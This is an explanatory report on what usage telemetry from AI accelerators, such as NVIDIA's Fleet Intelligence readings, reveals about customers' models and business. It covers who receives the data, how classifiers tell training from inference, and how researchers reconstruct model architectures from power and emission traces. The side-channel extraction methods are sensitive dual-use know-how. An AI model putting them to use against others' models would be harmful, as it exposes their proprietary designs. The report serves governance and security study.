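# What usage telemetry from AI accelerators reveals about customers' models and business

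## What accelerators record and who receives it

AI accelerators are chips for the heavy arithmetic of machine learning. Most are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs); Google's TPUs are another kind. Sensors and counters on the chip measure how busy it is, how much of its memory is in use, how much power it draws and how hot it runs. Engineers call these measurements usage telemetry. Operators, the companies that run data centres and clouds, need them to bill customers, find faulty parts and plan capacity. The readings change with the work the chip is doing, so someone who understands the connection can infer things about that work, even though the readings contain no code, no data and no part of a customer's model. How much that person can infer depends on which readings they receive and how often.

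On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA, the leading maker of accelerators, announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies whose business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to run a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool streams telemetry from each GPU to a service that NVIDIA hosts. NVIDIA said the requirement was a response to smuggling. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls. NVIDIA said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

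In December 2025 NVIDIA described Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 November 2026 that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with the tool to become official NVIDIA partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that BIS began requiring a licence that same month to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A sales executive at one NVIDIA partner with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the firm would install the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval.

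A default installation sends far more data than is needed to prove where each chip is. NVIDIA's paragraph on the new requirement gives no start date. It also doesn't specify which readings a provider must leave on, so it is unclear whether a provider could comply by sending only an inventory.

### What Fleet Intelligence sends

A small background program, called the agent, runs on every machine that holds GPUs. The agent is read-only, and NVIDIA (2026) publishes its source code so that customers can check what it collects. It gets most of its readings from DCGM, NVIDIA's software for reading GPU measurements across a data centre. A related interface, NVML, provides such measurements on a single machine.

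According to NVIDIA's *Configuration* page, the agent exports telemetry once a minute by default, and the operator can set the interval from one second to 24 hours. The table groups the main readings in NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* and gives the company's reason for collecting each.

| Reading | What it measures | Sent by default | NVIDIA's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of time the GPU is busy | Every minute | Planning capacity and scheduling jobs |
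| Memory used, free, reserved and total | Megabytes of the GPU's own memory | Every minute | Scheduling; judging how large a model or batch will fit |
| Power and cumulative energy | Watts at the moment; millijoules since the driver last loaded | Every minute | Policy and billing; finding the workloads or tenants that use most power |
| Temperature of the GPU and its memory | Degrees Celsius | Every minute | Explaining slowdowns and memory errors |
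| Core and memory clocks | Cycles per second, in megahertz | Every minute | Spotting chips that run slower than they should |
| Core activity and occupancy | Share of cycles with work assigned to the cores; how full the cores are | Every minute | Detailed performance analysis |
| Tensor-core activity, overall and by number format | Share of cycles in which the matrix-multiplying circuits are active | Every minute | Checking that deep-learning software uses these circuits; tuning training and inference |
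| Activity of the other arithmetic units | Share of cycles in use, by number format | Every minute | Tuning programs; sizing clusters for scientific computing |
| Memory-interface activity | Share of cycles in which data moves to or from the GPU's memory | Every minute | Recognising work that memory speed holds back |
| PCIe traffic | Bytes in and out over the link to the host computer | Every minute | Finding bottlenecks |
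| NVLink traffic | Bytes in and out over the links to other GPUs | Every minute | Finding imbalances among GPUs that share a job |
| Error counts | Faults in memory, links and drivers | Every minute | Finding parts to repair or retire |
| Machine details | Serial numbers, network addresses, hardware and software versions | At first and on change, with an hourly inventory check | Inventory, compatibility and troubleshooting |
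| Attestation | Signed evidence about the GPU's firmware and configuration | Daily | Confirming that the GPU is genuine and unaltered |

NVIDIA draws inferences about the customer's work from some of these readings. The company suggests that high memory-interface activity with moderate core activity points to a job limited by memory bandwidth. It links one tensor-core reading to "quantized" inference, which means running a finished model with its numbers rounded to save memory. Another reading, of the graphics engine, distinguishes rendering from pure computation. Engineers need clues like these to tune programs, but they are also available to anyone else who holds the readings.

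The sampling rate is the number of readings per second, measured in hertz (Hz). One reading a minute is about 0.017 Hz, and the agent's fastest setting is 1 Hz. Some of the readings are running totals, which include activity between readings, so a slow rate loses less information. For example, if the energy counter rises by 36 million millijoules (36,000 joules) between two readings 60 seconds apart, the chip drew an average of 600 watts over that minute.

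The operator can also limit what leaves the machine. The configuration page describes how to exclude whole groups of readings, leave metrics out of the export altogether, and write the data to local files instead. One of NVIDIA's examples turns off the profiling group, which provides the detailed activity figures for the cores and arithmetic units.

### What the readings mean physically

GPU utilization is the best-known of these figures and the easiest to misread. In NVML, it is the share of the last sampling period during which the GPU was running at least one program, not the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that was used. A large GPU has more than a hundred cores, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and a program that occupies just one for the whole period produces a reading of 100%. So does a program that spends the period waiting for data from another chip.

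The profiling figures reflect the chip's arithmetic more directly. Core activity is the share of cycles in which a core has at least one group of threads assigned to it, although those threads may be waiting for data. Tensor-core activity measures use of the circuits that multiply matrices (grids of numbers), the operation that makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic. If utilization is 100% and tensor-core activity is 15%, the chip is occupied but is doing a small part of the matrix arithmetic it could do.

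Power draw rises with activity because switching transistors and moving data both use energy. A data-centre GPU draws hundreds of watts under load and much less when idle. Temperature follows power with a delay because the metal and coolant take time to warm up, so temperature readings blur quick changes. The clock speed, which is the number of cycles the chip completes per second, falls when the chip reaches a power or heat limit. A drop therefore often indicates sustained heavy work or poor cooling.

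Memory used is the amount of GPU memory that programs have reserved. The figure can overstate what the programs need, because common AI software reserves a large block at the start and divides it up later. PCIe traffic is data moving between the GPU and its host computer, such as inputs and results. NVLink traffic is data moving directly between GPUs, and it is heavy mainly when several GPUs work on one model.

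### Training, inference and the patterns they leave

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by its own grid of numbers, called weights or parameters, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are what the model has learned, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The type, number and width of the layers make up the model's architecture.

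A forward pass runs an input through all the layers, from first to last. During training, the program then compares the output with the desired one and works from the last layer back to the first, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly. It processes many examples together in a batch, and each round of forward pass, backward pass and adjustment is one step. A long training run takes many thousands of steps.

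Inference is the use of a finished model and needs only the forward pass. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and for each new piece the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again. Operators process many users' requests in one batch so that the requests share each fetch.

Training uses more memory than inference for the same model because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the program also stores extra values for each weight. When many chips train one model together, each typically processes part of the batch, and then the chips combine their results. While they do, traffic on the links between them rises and matrix arithmetic often drops, so power rises and falls with each training step. During inference, the load depends on when people send requests.

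### How a side channel works

A side channel is a measurable by-product of computation from which an observer can infer a hidden fact. The hidden fact has to affect something physical, such as the time an operation takes or the current it draws. The observer records that effect over time as a trace, then interprets the trace with a formula or by comparing it with traces from known programs.

The duration of an operation gives some information about the width of a layer, although no reading records the width itself. A square grid of weights with *n* rows and *n* columns holds *n*² numbers, so doubling *n* quadruples the multiplications for each input. A chip working at the same efficiency then needs about four times as long. Processing four times as many inputs would increase the total arithmetic by the same amount, so someone with only the duration could not tell whether the layer was wider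 or the inputs more numerous. A second reading, such as memory use, may distinguish the two.

Sampling rate also limits what telemetry can reveal, because following a repeating pattern requires more than two readings per repetition. For a four-second training step, that means more than one reading every two seconds. Fleet Intelligence exceeds this rate at its fastest setting but falls far short of it at its default. A layer that takes a thousandth of a second would require more than 2,000 readings a second. Minute-by-minute data cannot follow individual layers, but it can still show when a job starts and stops, how much memory it holds and how heavily it uses the chip on average.

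By "side channels", hardware security researchers usually mean power consumption, electromagnetic fields or sound. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists all three as ways information can leak from a chip, and adds that the techniques for exploiting them keep improving, with newer ones using machine learning to defeat established defences. Whoever receives telemetry is spared the hardest part of this work, which is obtaining a measurement, because the readings arrive in digital form with the time and the GPU's identity attached. But telemetry is sampled far less often than a laboratory instrument can manage, so laboratory results do not necessarily apply to it.

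### Who can read the records

A tenant, a customer who rents computing capacity, can generally read the counters of the GPUs it rents. NVIDIA offers Fleet Intelligence free to tenants as well as to owners and operators, and a tenant who enrols its machines can choose to give its cloud provider access. NVIDIA's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* describes this as a way to get faster debugging and support, and the role for cloud providers includes slightly more hardware detail than the ordinary viewer's role. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* add that a provider can set its own alerts on a tenant's resources. The November requirement instead obliges the provider, and the tenant whose work produces the readings need not be a party to the arrangement.

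Another tenant on the same chip has much less access to this data. Operators sometimes divide one GPU among several customers, and a properly configured system does not let one customer read another's counters. The customers may still compete for memory bandwidth or power, however, so one customer's heavy job may slow another's programs. The second customer can detect the slowdown by timing its own work. How much this reveals depends on how strictly the operator has partitioned the chip.

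Operators have the broadest view. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, surveyed what cloud companies hold about their customers, using public documents, privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers, large and small. They sorted the information into five kinds:

- Customer information, such as names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Operators already collect it.
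- Billing data, i.e. which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours. Operators collect this too, and a customer can hardly alter it.
- Cluster-level data, such as power consumption and network traffic between machines. Operators collect it to keep the service healthy.
- Node-level data, from inside a single machine, such as how busy the accelerator's cores and memory are. Existing tools can collect it, and some operators do.
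- Workload-level data, which means the code, the training data and the settings of the training run. Operators typically cannot keep or inspect these, by design.

The first two kinds of data alone reveal a lot. If an operator knows that a company rented, say, 10,000 GPUs for three months, it can work out the most computation the company could have carried out there. Power and network data then narrow down how the company used the GPUs. The providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect cluster- and node-level characteristics and use them to understand customers' workloads, in order to improve their services. The study also found that operators share customer and usage records with third parties for fraud prevention and marketing, and with governments where the law requires it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge in a note that collecting and analysing certain metadata could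 expose details of a customer's data.

The interviews in that survey ran from October 2023 to February 2024 and the privacy policies date from 2022 to 2024, so operators may have rewritten their terms since. Collection of node-level data seems to be increasing. NVIDIA's *Capacity and Fleet Management*, part of its requirements for AI clouds, defines metrics for standard monitoring and reporting of fleet health. Lambda, one of the companies whose policies Heim and colleagues consulted, was among the early users of Fleet Intelligence. Neither fact establishes what a given operator may do with a tenant's telemetry under their current contract.

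Chip makers used to receive little of this data because they had little access to a chip after selling it. NVIDIA now receives it through Fleet Intelligence, since it hosts the portal and the data behind it. NVIDIA's *Settings* page gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. At one reading a minute, that is 525,600 readings of each metric for each GPU. NVIDIA also collects what it calls "anonymous signals" about faults and errors across all installations, for use in models that predict failures. A manufacturer with data from many operators can make comparisons that no single operator can. Its agreements with customers determine whether it may use their detailed telemetry in this way.

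Outsiders cannot read the accelerators' counters, so they must take their own measurements. Close to the machine, they might pick up electromagnetic emissions or noise. Further away, they are more likely to use the building's total electricity supply, a figure the electricity company already has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of about 150 kilowatts. Infrared imaging can reveal a data centre by its heat. Measurements at this distance cover every tenant in the building, so they are better evidence of large-scale computing than of what one customer is doing.

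Regulators' access is the least settled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that records from Fleet Intelligence are used in BIS audits, whose stated subject is the identity and location of chips. A customer can already request an inventory report as a PDF with NVIDIA's digital signature, which would serve that purpose without minute-by-minute telemetry. Heim and colleagues go further, proposing that operators act as intermediaries that keep usage records and check, for example, whether a customer has reported a large training run. A regulator could obtain high-level utilization data on request, but the operator would keep the details unless an investigation or court case called for them. Usage data appeals to regulators because current rules rely on developers' own figures. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model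 has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking the computation that a developer reports.

On-chip metering would provide such a means by having the accelerator keep a trustworthy count of its operations. Ansari compares three designs. The first scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which deducts from a usage allowance; 10,000 of them would use less than 1% of an NVIDIA H100's transistor budget. The second puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all instructions and data going to and from the accelerator. The third, and cheapest, adapts the H100's existing counters for arithmetic, memory accesses, link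 traffic and power, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that a user can reset them. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to build and another four years to spread widely. The secure meters that O'Gara and colleagues describe would count arithmetic operations, instructions, tensor-core use and the volume of data moving through memory and off the chip. Most of these quantities have close counterparts in the telemetry that Fleet Intelligence exports today, so giving a regulator access to the meters would raise much the same questions about what they disclose.

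## Telling what kind of work a chip is doing

At the most basic level, an observer can infer from usage telemetry whether a chip is training a model, running inference, doing scientific computing or sitting idle. Researchers call this workload classification. Regulators care about it because their rules on AI computing mostly concern training. Competitors might care because a company that starts training is probably building its own model.

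### Why the categories look different

Training has a repeating structure that is visible in power readings. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the power draw of individual NVIDIA GPUs, recorded ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, and its steps have the same parts as those of training from scratch. In these traces, the forward pass is a short stretch of high power. The backward pass lasts longer and its power varies more. The program occasionally pauses to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and power drops to near the level of a GPU that is ready but not computing.

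Another clue is the brief dip in power at the end of each training step, when the chip adjusts the model's weights. During this phase it mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic. Inference has no such phase. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the adjustment did the most to make training stand out. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. The probe took 10 million readings a second. Cutting that to about 39,000 made little difference, but Fleet Intelligence takes only one reading a second at its fastest setting.

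The pattern is stronger when many GPUs train one model, because they all pause together to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the power draw of a whole data centre. In the simulation, which is based on published measurements, a training step takes about a second and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, the training steps changed the power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

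Inference on a language model has two phases. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the answer piece by piece (decode). Prefill is brief and draws a lot of power, while decode lasts longer and draws less because the chip is often waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Requests normally arrive at irregular times, which blurs this power pattern. But when Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests finished and restarted at similar times. Power then rose and fell regularly, so a regular cycle does not prove that a chip is training a model.

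An idle chip may have no program loaded, or it may have one that is waiting for work. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses readings taken every second for 31 days from 756 GPUs in an academic cluster. One of the GPUs, an L40S, drew about 35 watts with no program loaded, but about 110 watts with a program loaded and doing almost nothing. Long-running jobs that served users' requests used 48% of their energy in this waiting state, while training jobs used 6%. How often a chip waits is therefore a further clue to whether it is serving users or training.

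Scientific programs vary more than AI programs do. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared inference on a small language model with a materials simulation, both running on an AMD accelerator. The simulation used the accelerator only to invert matrices and did the rest on the host computer. The accelerator stayed near its idle power of about 170 watts most of the time, with occasional bursts above its rated limit. Each round of the simulation took tens of seconds, compared with a few seconds for the language model. Jain and colleagues concluded that no single figure, whether average or peak power, is enough to characterise a program, and instead group programs by how often power reaches each level.

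### Arithmetic per byte moved

A program's speed may depend on how fast the chip can calculate or on how fast it can fetch data. The roofline model, a standard way of analysing performance, distinguishes the two cases by arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP the program performs for each byte it moves to or from the chip's memory. A chip's balance point is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its peak memory rate. A program is memory-bound if its arithmetic intensity is below the balance point and compute-bound if it is above.

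Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, estimated intensity from ordinary DCGM readings. They multiplied the share of cycles in which a circuit was active by that circuit's peak rate. A hypothetical chip that can perform 10 trillion FLOP and move 2 trillion bytes a second has a balance point of 5 FLOP per byte. If its arithmetic circuits are active for 20% of cycles and its memory interface for 60%, it performs about 2 trillion FLOP and moves 1.2 trillion bytes a second. The intensity is about 1.7 FLOP per byte, which is below the balance point, so the program is memory-bound. The peak rates cancel out of this comparison, so an observer who doesn't know them can check which percentage is larger.

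Training and prefill tend to have high arithmetic intensity because the chip uses each weight it fetches on many inputs. Decode does much less arithmetic per weight fetched and is usually memory-bound.

However, intensity alone cannot identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), and 101 of them (35%) fell within training's range of intensities. Image-recognition models entered the range when they processed large batches. Prefill on versions of GPT-2, an older language model, matched training almost exactly. To tell such cases from training, an observer needs to know how the readings change over time.

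### From a trace to a label

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine NVML readings, taken once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They cut each trace into overlapping windows, which in their main test last 30 seconds and start every 15 seconds.

They then reduce each window to 166 numbers, called features. Most of these (117) are simple statistics, such as the mean, range and standard deviation of each reading. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a reading follows its own values from 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. Other features include the ratio of power to utilization, how closely power and memory use rise and fall together, how fast memory use grows, and how much of the window the chip spends idle.

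A made-up example shows why they need so many. Suppose a training job repeatedly draws 600 watts for four seconds and then 400 watts for one second, while an inference job draws a steady 560 watts. Both jobs average 560 watts, but the standard deviation is 80 watts for the training job and zero for the inference job. The training job's autocorrelation is 1 when its power trace is shifted by five seconds, meaning the trace matches itself perfectly, and −0.25 when it is shifted by one or two seconds, which together indicate a five-second cycle.

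Researchers then train a classifier on windows from runs whose category they already know. Rahman and Tajdari got the best results from a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts a window by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varies by more than a certain amount. Training chooses the tests that best separate the known examples, and it gives each tree a different random sample of the data so that the trees don't all make the same mistakes. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results, was about eight percentage points less accurate, so combinations of features evidently matter.

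To classify an unknown trace, the observer computes the same features and runs them through the trees, which together give a probability that the window shows training. The observer sets how high that probability must be for the window to count as training. For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari use one forest to separate AI work from other work and another to separate training from inference. The second forest doesn't use absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so its results depend less on which models and chips it was trained on.

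### Accuracy across nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idling. They disguised nearly half the training runs for a separate part of the study. The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly as training or not training. It flagged 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and mistakenly flagged 3.06% of other windows (its false-positive rate).

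The researchers kept all windows from a run together, in either the training data or the test data. This matters because neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so a classifier trained on one will easily recognise the next. But runs of the same program could still appear in both sets. In a stricter test, on undisguised work only, they trained the classifier without any runs of one program, then tested it on that program. Average accuracy was 97.6%, which is the better guide to how the method would do on unfamiliar code.

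The classifier also transferred well to new hardware. Rahman and Tajdari built it with data from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and above 99% for the B200. (These scores appear to cover only undisguised runs, which would explain why they exceed the overall 98.2%.) Results were worse when the data came from a single GPU model. Accuracy stayed above 90% from one data-centre model to another, but often fell below 50% from a consumer card to a data-centre GPU. A company with records from many kinds of chip, such as NVIDIA or a large cloud, would not have this problem. However, many of the same programs ran on several of the chips, so the test is better evidence of how the classifier would perform on new hardware than on new customers.

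Several conditions in the study were easier than those in a commercial data centre. All the experiments ran on single machines with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference for many simultaneous users or large data-processing jobs, both of which are common in clouds. They took readings about once a second, and accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows. At Fleet Intelligence's default of one reading a minute, a 30-second window would contain at most one reading. Collecting thirty readings would take half an hour, and they did not test whether a classifier could work with readings a minute apart.

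The sampling rate matters more when there are fewer kinds of reading. Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect training from a data centre's total power alone, by looking for the regular cycle of training steps in five-minute traces. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate when the meter took 20 readings a second, and it worked nearly as well at two a second. At one reading a second it detected only 33%, because the steps were too fast for the meter to capture. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier probably works at that rate because it uses eight other kinds of reading and analyses each GPU separately.

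### When few tenants are training

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly wrong flags if training is rare. Suppose an operator has 1,000 tenants, of which 10 are training, and checks one window from each. With 98.9% recall and a 3.06% false-positive rate, the classifier would flag about all 10 training tenants and about 30 of the other 990, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

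The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common training is. If 100 of the 1,000 tenants were training, about 78% of flags would be correct, and if 500 were, about 97% would be. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, where most runs were training, 97.4% of flagged windows were correct. An operator whose tenants mostly run inference should expect a much lower share. It could require a higher probability before flagging a tenant, but it would then miss more training.

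Checking each tenant again helps if the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong flag does not make the next more likely. If the operator acts only when two separate windows are both flagged, the chance of wrongly flagging a tenant both times is 0.0306 × 0.0306, or about 0.09%. That amounts to roughly one of the 990 tenants. The chance of catching a tenant that is training falls only slightly, from 98.9% to 97.8%, and about 10 of every 11 flags are correct.

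In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a tenant whose normal work resembles training today will probably resemble it tomorrow. Suppose this is true of half the 30 wrongly flagged tenants. However many windows the operator checks, those 15 stay flagged along with the 10 that are training, so at most 40% of flags are right. Kimpson and colleagues give examples of what could cause such persistent errors. Bulk inference can repeat the same operations in step across many chips, and some GPUs' power controllers produce a slow cycle.

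Longer observation also produces more false flags. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at a 3.06% false-positive rate, a tenant that never trains anything would be wrongly flagged about 88 times a day. The operator therefore needs a rule for combining windows. Kimpson and colleagues score each five-minute window against windows known to contain no large training run, and raise an alarm only when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. Their rule raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without such a run. They warn that false alarms in a real facility could be more correlated, for example because of background work that continues for weeks, and recommend setting the threshold from that facility's own records.

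A different kind of evidence, such as billing data, may help more than another window of telemetry. A flagged tenant that rents only a single GPU isn't training a frontier model, though it might be training something small.

### What operators already derive for each job

Large computing centres routinely connect telemetry to individual jobs. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, records where and when each job ran, and an operator can match those records with the time and machine name on each reading. Cankur and colleagues did this for 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer for open science, using DCGM readings taken every ten seconds in March 2025. Using the roofline method, they classified 81% of the jobs as memory-bound.

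The readings for different number formats hinted at each job's purpose. Of the Perlmutter jobs, 44% used only the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need for precision and AI models seldom use. Another 18% combined 64-bit arithmetic with the tensor cores. Cankur and colleagues could also check how well users had judged their memory needs, and found that 55% of the jobs that specifically requested GPUs with 80 gigabytes never used more than half of it.

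Other centres keep similar records. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a university cluster with readings every tenth of a second, where half of all jobs had an average core utilization below 5%. The multi-GPU jobs it examined exchanged data at highly regular intervals, as one would expect of training. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of software that advises users on running language models, describes a cluster where the scheduler's own records include a summary of resource use for about 92% of jobs. An operator there could compare jobs without setting up new monitoring.

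Power readings from whole rows of machines also differ between training and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the rated power unused at peak, because the GPUs peaked together, while inference left about 21%.

Operators can sometimes classify work more easily from a job scheduler's metadata. Lei and colleagues searched this metadata for keywords to sort jobs into training, batch inference and serving, though they caution that the labels are approximate. This method works where users submit jobs to a shared scheduler. A cloud tenant that rents whole machines may run its own scheduler, and the operator would then have to rely more on telemetry. Most of the detailed published studies come from universities and public laboratories, so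 they don't show how often commercial clouds classify work this way. Some providers did tell Heim and colleagues that they analyse their customers' workloads.

### Telling one architecture from another

Classifiers can make finer distinctions than training versus inference. Early work mostly aimed to catch misuse. PNNL (2019), a US national laboratory, reported over 95% accuracy at telling illicit programs from authorised ones on four generations of GPU machines. MIT later challenged researchers to identify the type of deep-learning job from its telemetry with 95% accuracy.

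Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published the data and the first results in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They labelled 3,430 training jobs on NVIDIA V100 GPUs, covering 26 architectures for images, language and graphs. Some architectures were closely related, such as versions of one image-recognition network with 11, 16 and 19 layers. The classifiers received about 60 seconds of data from each GPU, at roughly nine readings a second. The readings covered GPU and memory utilization, used and free memory, power, and the temperatures of the GPU and its memory.

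The best result, 93.02%, came from a random forest using windows from the middle of a run. Its inputs were 28 numbers per window describing how much each reading varied and how each pair of readings varied together. Windows from the start of a run gave at most about 83%. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because many programs begin by loading and preparing data in much the same way. In a separate test with another type of classifier, the variability of GPU utilization and the variability of power draw were two of the three most useful features.

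Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) passed the 95% target in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* by using the whole run. They divided each run into 100 or 1,000 equal parts and calculated the mean or standard deviation of each type of reading in each part. The number of parts made little difference, which suggests that slow telemetry could also reveal a lot about a long job, since a 100-minute run sampled once a minute would produce 100 readings. But they summarized many frequent readings in each part, whereas most readings in a slow trace would be single snapshots.

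The 95% figure probably overstates how well the method would work on new jobs. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 traces, and Weiss and colleagues split the data by trace. Traces from the same job could therefore be used both to build the classifier and to test it. GPUs that share a training job do nearly the same work at the same time, which makes the test easier.

Both studies were also closed-set tests, meaning the classifier had trained on every architecture in the test. For a customer's new design, such a classifier can only return whichever of the 26 architectures fits best. To describe an unfamiliar model, an observer would have to infer the number and width of its layers from the trace.

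## Recovering a model's architecture from traces

Researchers have reconstructed the layers of unfamiliar models very accurately, but mostly from traces recorded at least a thousand times a second, far more often than usage telemetry is sampled. In the experiment closest to ordinary telemetry, researchers identified models from a short list of candidates instead of reconstructing their layers.

### Why layers leave marks

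A GPU runs each operation in a network, such as multiplying by a grid of weights, as a separate small program spread across many cores. Each operation starts only after the previous one has finished, and the cores idle for an instant in between, so the current falls sharply. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) detected these drops with a magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable. The drops show where one operation ends and the next begins.

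Between the drops, the amount of power depends on the operation. Some of a chip's power leaks away whether or not the chip is working. The rest goes into switching transistors, and Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for this part:

*P* = α × *C* × *V*² × *f*

Here α measures how much of the time the transistors are switching, *C* is the electrical capacitance they charge, *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. Software cannot change the capacitance, but it largely determines α. At the same voltage and clock frequency, an operation with twice the α needs twice the switching power.

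Operations also differ in how long they last and how much data they move. A convolutional layer, the main component of many image-recognition models, slides small grids of weights called filters across an image. This takes a lot of arithmetic, so the layer runs for a comparatively long time. A pooling layer shrinks the image, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small patch, and finishes quickly. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, recorded the radio emissions of several GPUs and found that the strength of the emissions rose and fell with the GPU's memory reads and writes, which follow a different pattern in each type of layer. They could distinguish the layers of a convolutional network and of a small transformer, the type of architecture behind most language models.

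The marks in a trace depend on the kind of operation the chip is running. Maia and colleagues found that the size of the input also affected them, but its values made no visible difference. A larger batch occupies more cores and strengthens the signal until all the cores are busy. Beyond that point, increasing the batch size makes each operation take longer.

The trace a layer leaves can also depend on software. Xiao and colleagues found that the same convolutional layer looked different depending on which algorithm the GPU used to calculate the convolution.

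### Matching and reconstruction

The simpler approach is to match the trace against a library of known models, using a classifier trained on their traces. Coarse data can be enough, even if it doesn't show individual layers, because the observer only has to tell the candidates apart. In *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs*, for example, O'Brien Weiss (2023) predicted architectures from aggregate GPU profiles, without a time series. But matching works only if the library contains the right model.

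No library could contain every possible model. Xiao and colleagues calculate that a 100-layer network built from five types of layer could have about 10⁷⁰ different layer sequences. An observer can instead reconstruct the sequence piece by piece, which requires learning only what each type of layer looks like in a trace.

Maia and colleagues first use a classifier to label each reading in the trace with the operation that probably produced it. The classifier also uses the readings before and after, since some operations usually follow others. A run of readings with the same label counts as one operation. Other small networks then estimate each layer's settings, such as the size of its filters, from the length and strength of that layer's stretch of signal and the next one.

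These estimates are rarely whole numbers and often contradict each other, so the last stage makes them consistent. Suppose one layer is estimated to produce 62.2 outputs and the next to take 65.1 inputs, when the two must be the same whole number. Maia and colleagues choose the values that minimise the sum of the squared changes to the estimates, which here gives 64. The calculation covers all the layers at once, so a good estimate for one layer can correct a poor one for its neighbour.

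The amount of arithmetic in a layer can also reveal its width. In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found that the amount of arithmetic was roughly proportional to a measurement of the layer's part of the trace. They used the trace to estimate the arithmetic, then solved for the number of filters, which is the layer's width. For example, if a layer applies 3-by-3 filters at 56 × 56 positions on an input with 64 channels (separate grids of numbers), each filter needs 56 × 56 × 3 × 3 × 64 multiplications, or about 1.8 million. If the trace suggests about 116 million multiplications, the layer has about 64 filters. The observer has to know the layer's other settings first, and an error in any of them changes the answer.

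Researchers often score a reconstruction by edit distance, the smallest number of operations they would have to add, remove or replace to obtain the true sequence. They divide this number by the length of the true sequence, so zero is perfect and 0.2 means one correction for every five operations.

### Energon: power and temperature from a data-centre GPU

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers running inference, using only power and temperature readings, which NVIDIA's software shows to users without administrator rights. Many translation models have an encoder, a stack of transformer layers that reads the input, and a decoder, a second stack that writes the output piece by piece. Each layer has several "attention heads" that work in parallel, each relating the pieces of text to one another in a different way.

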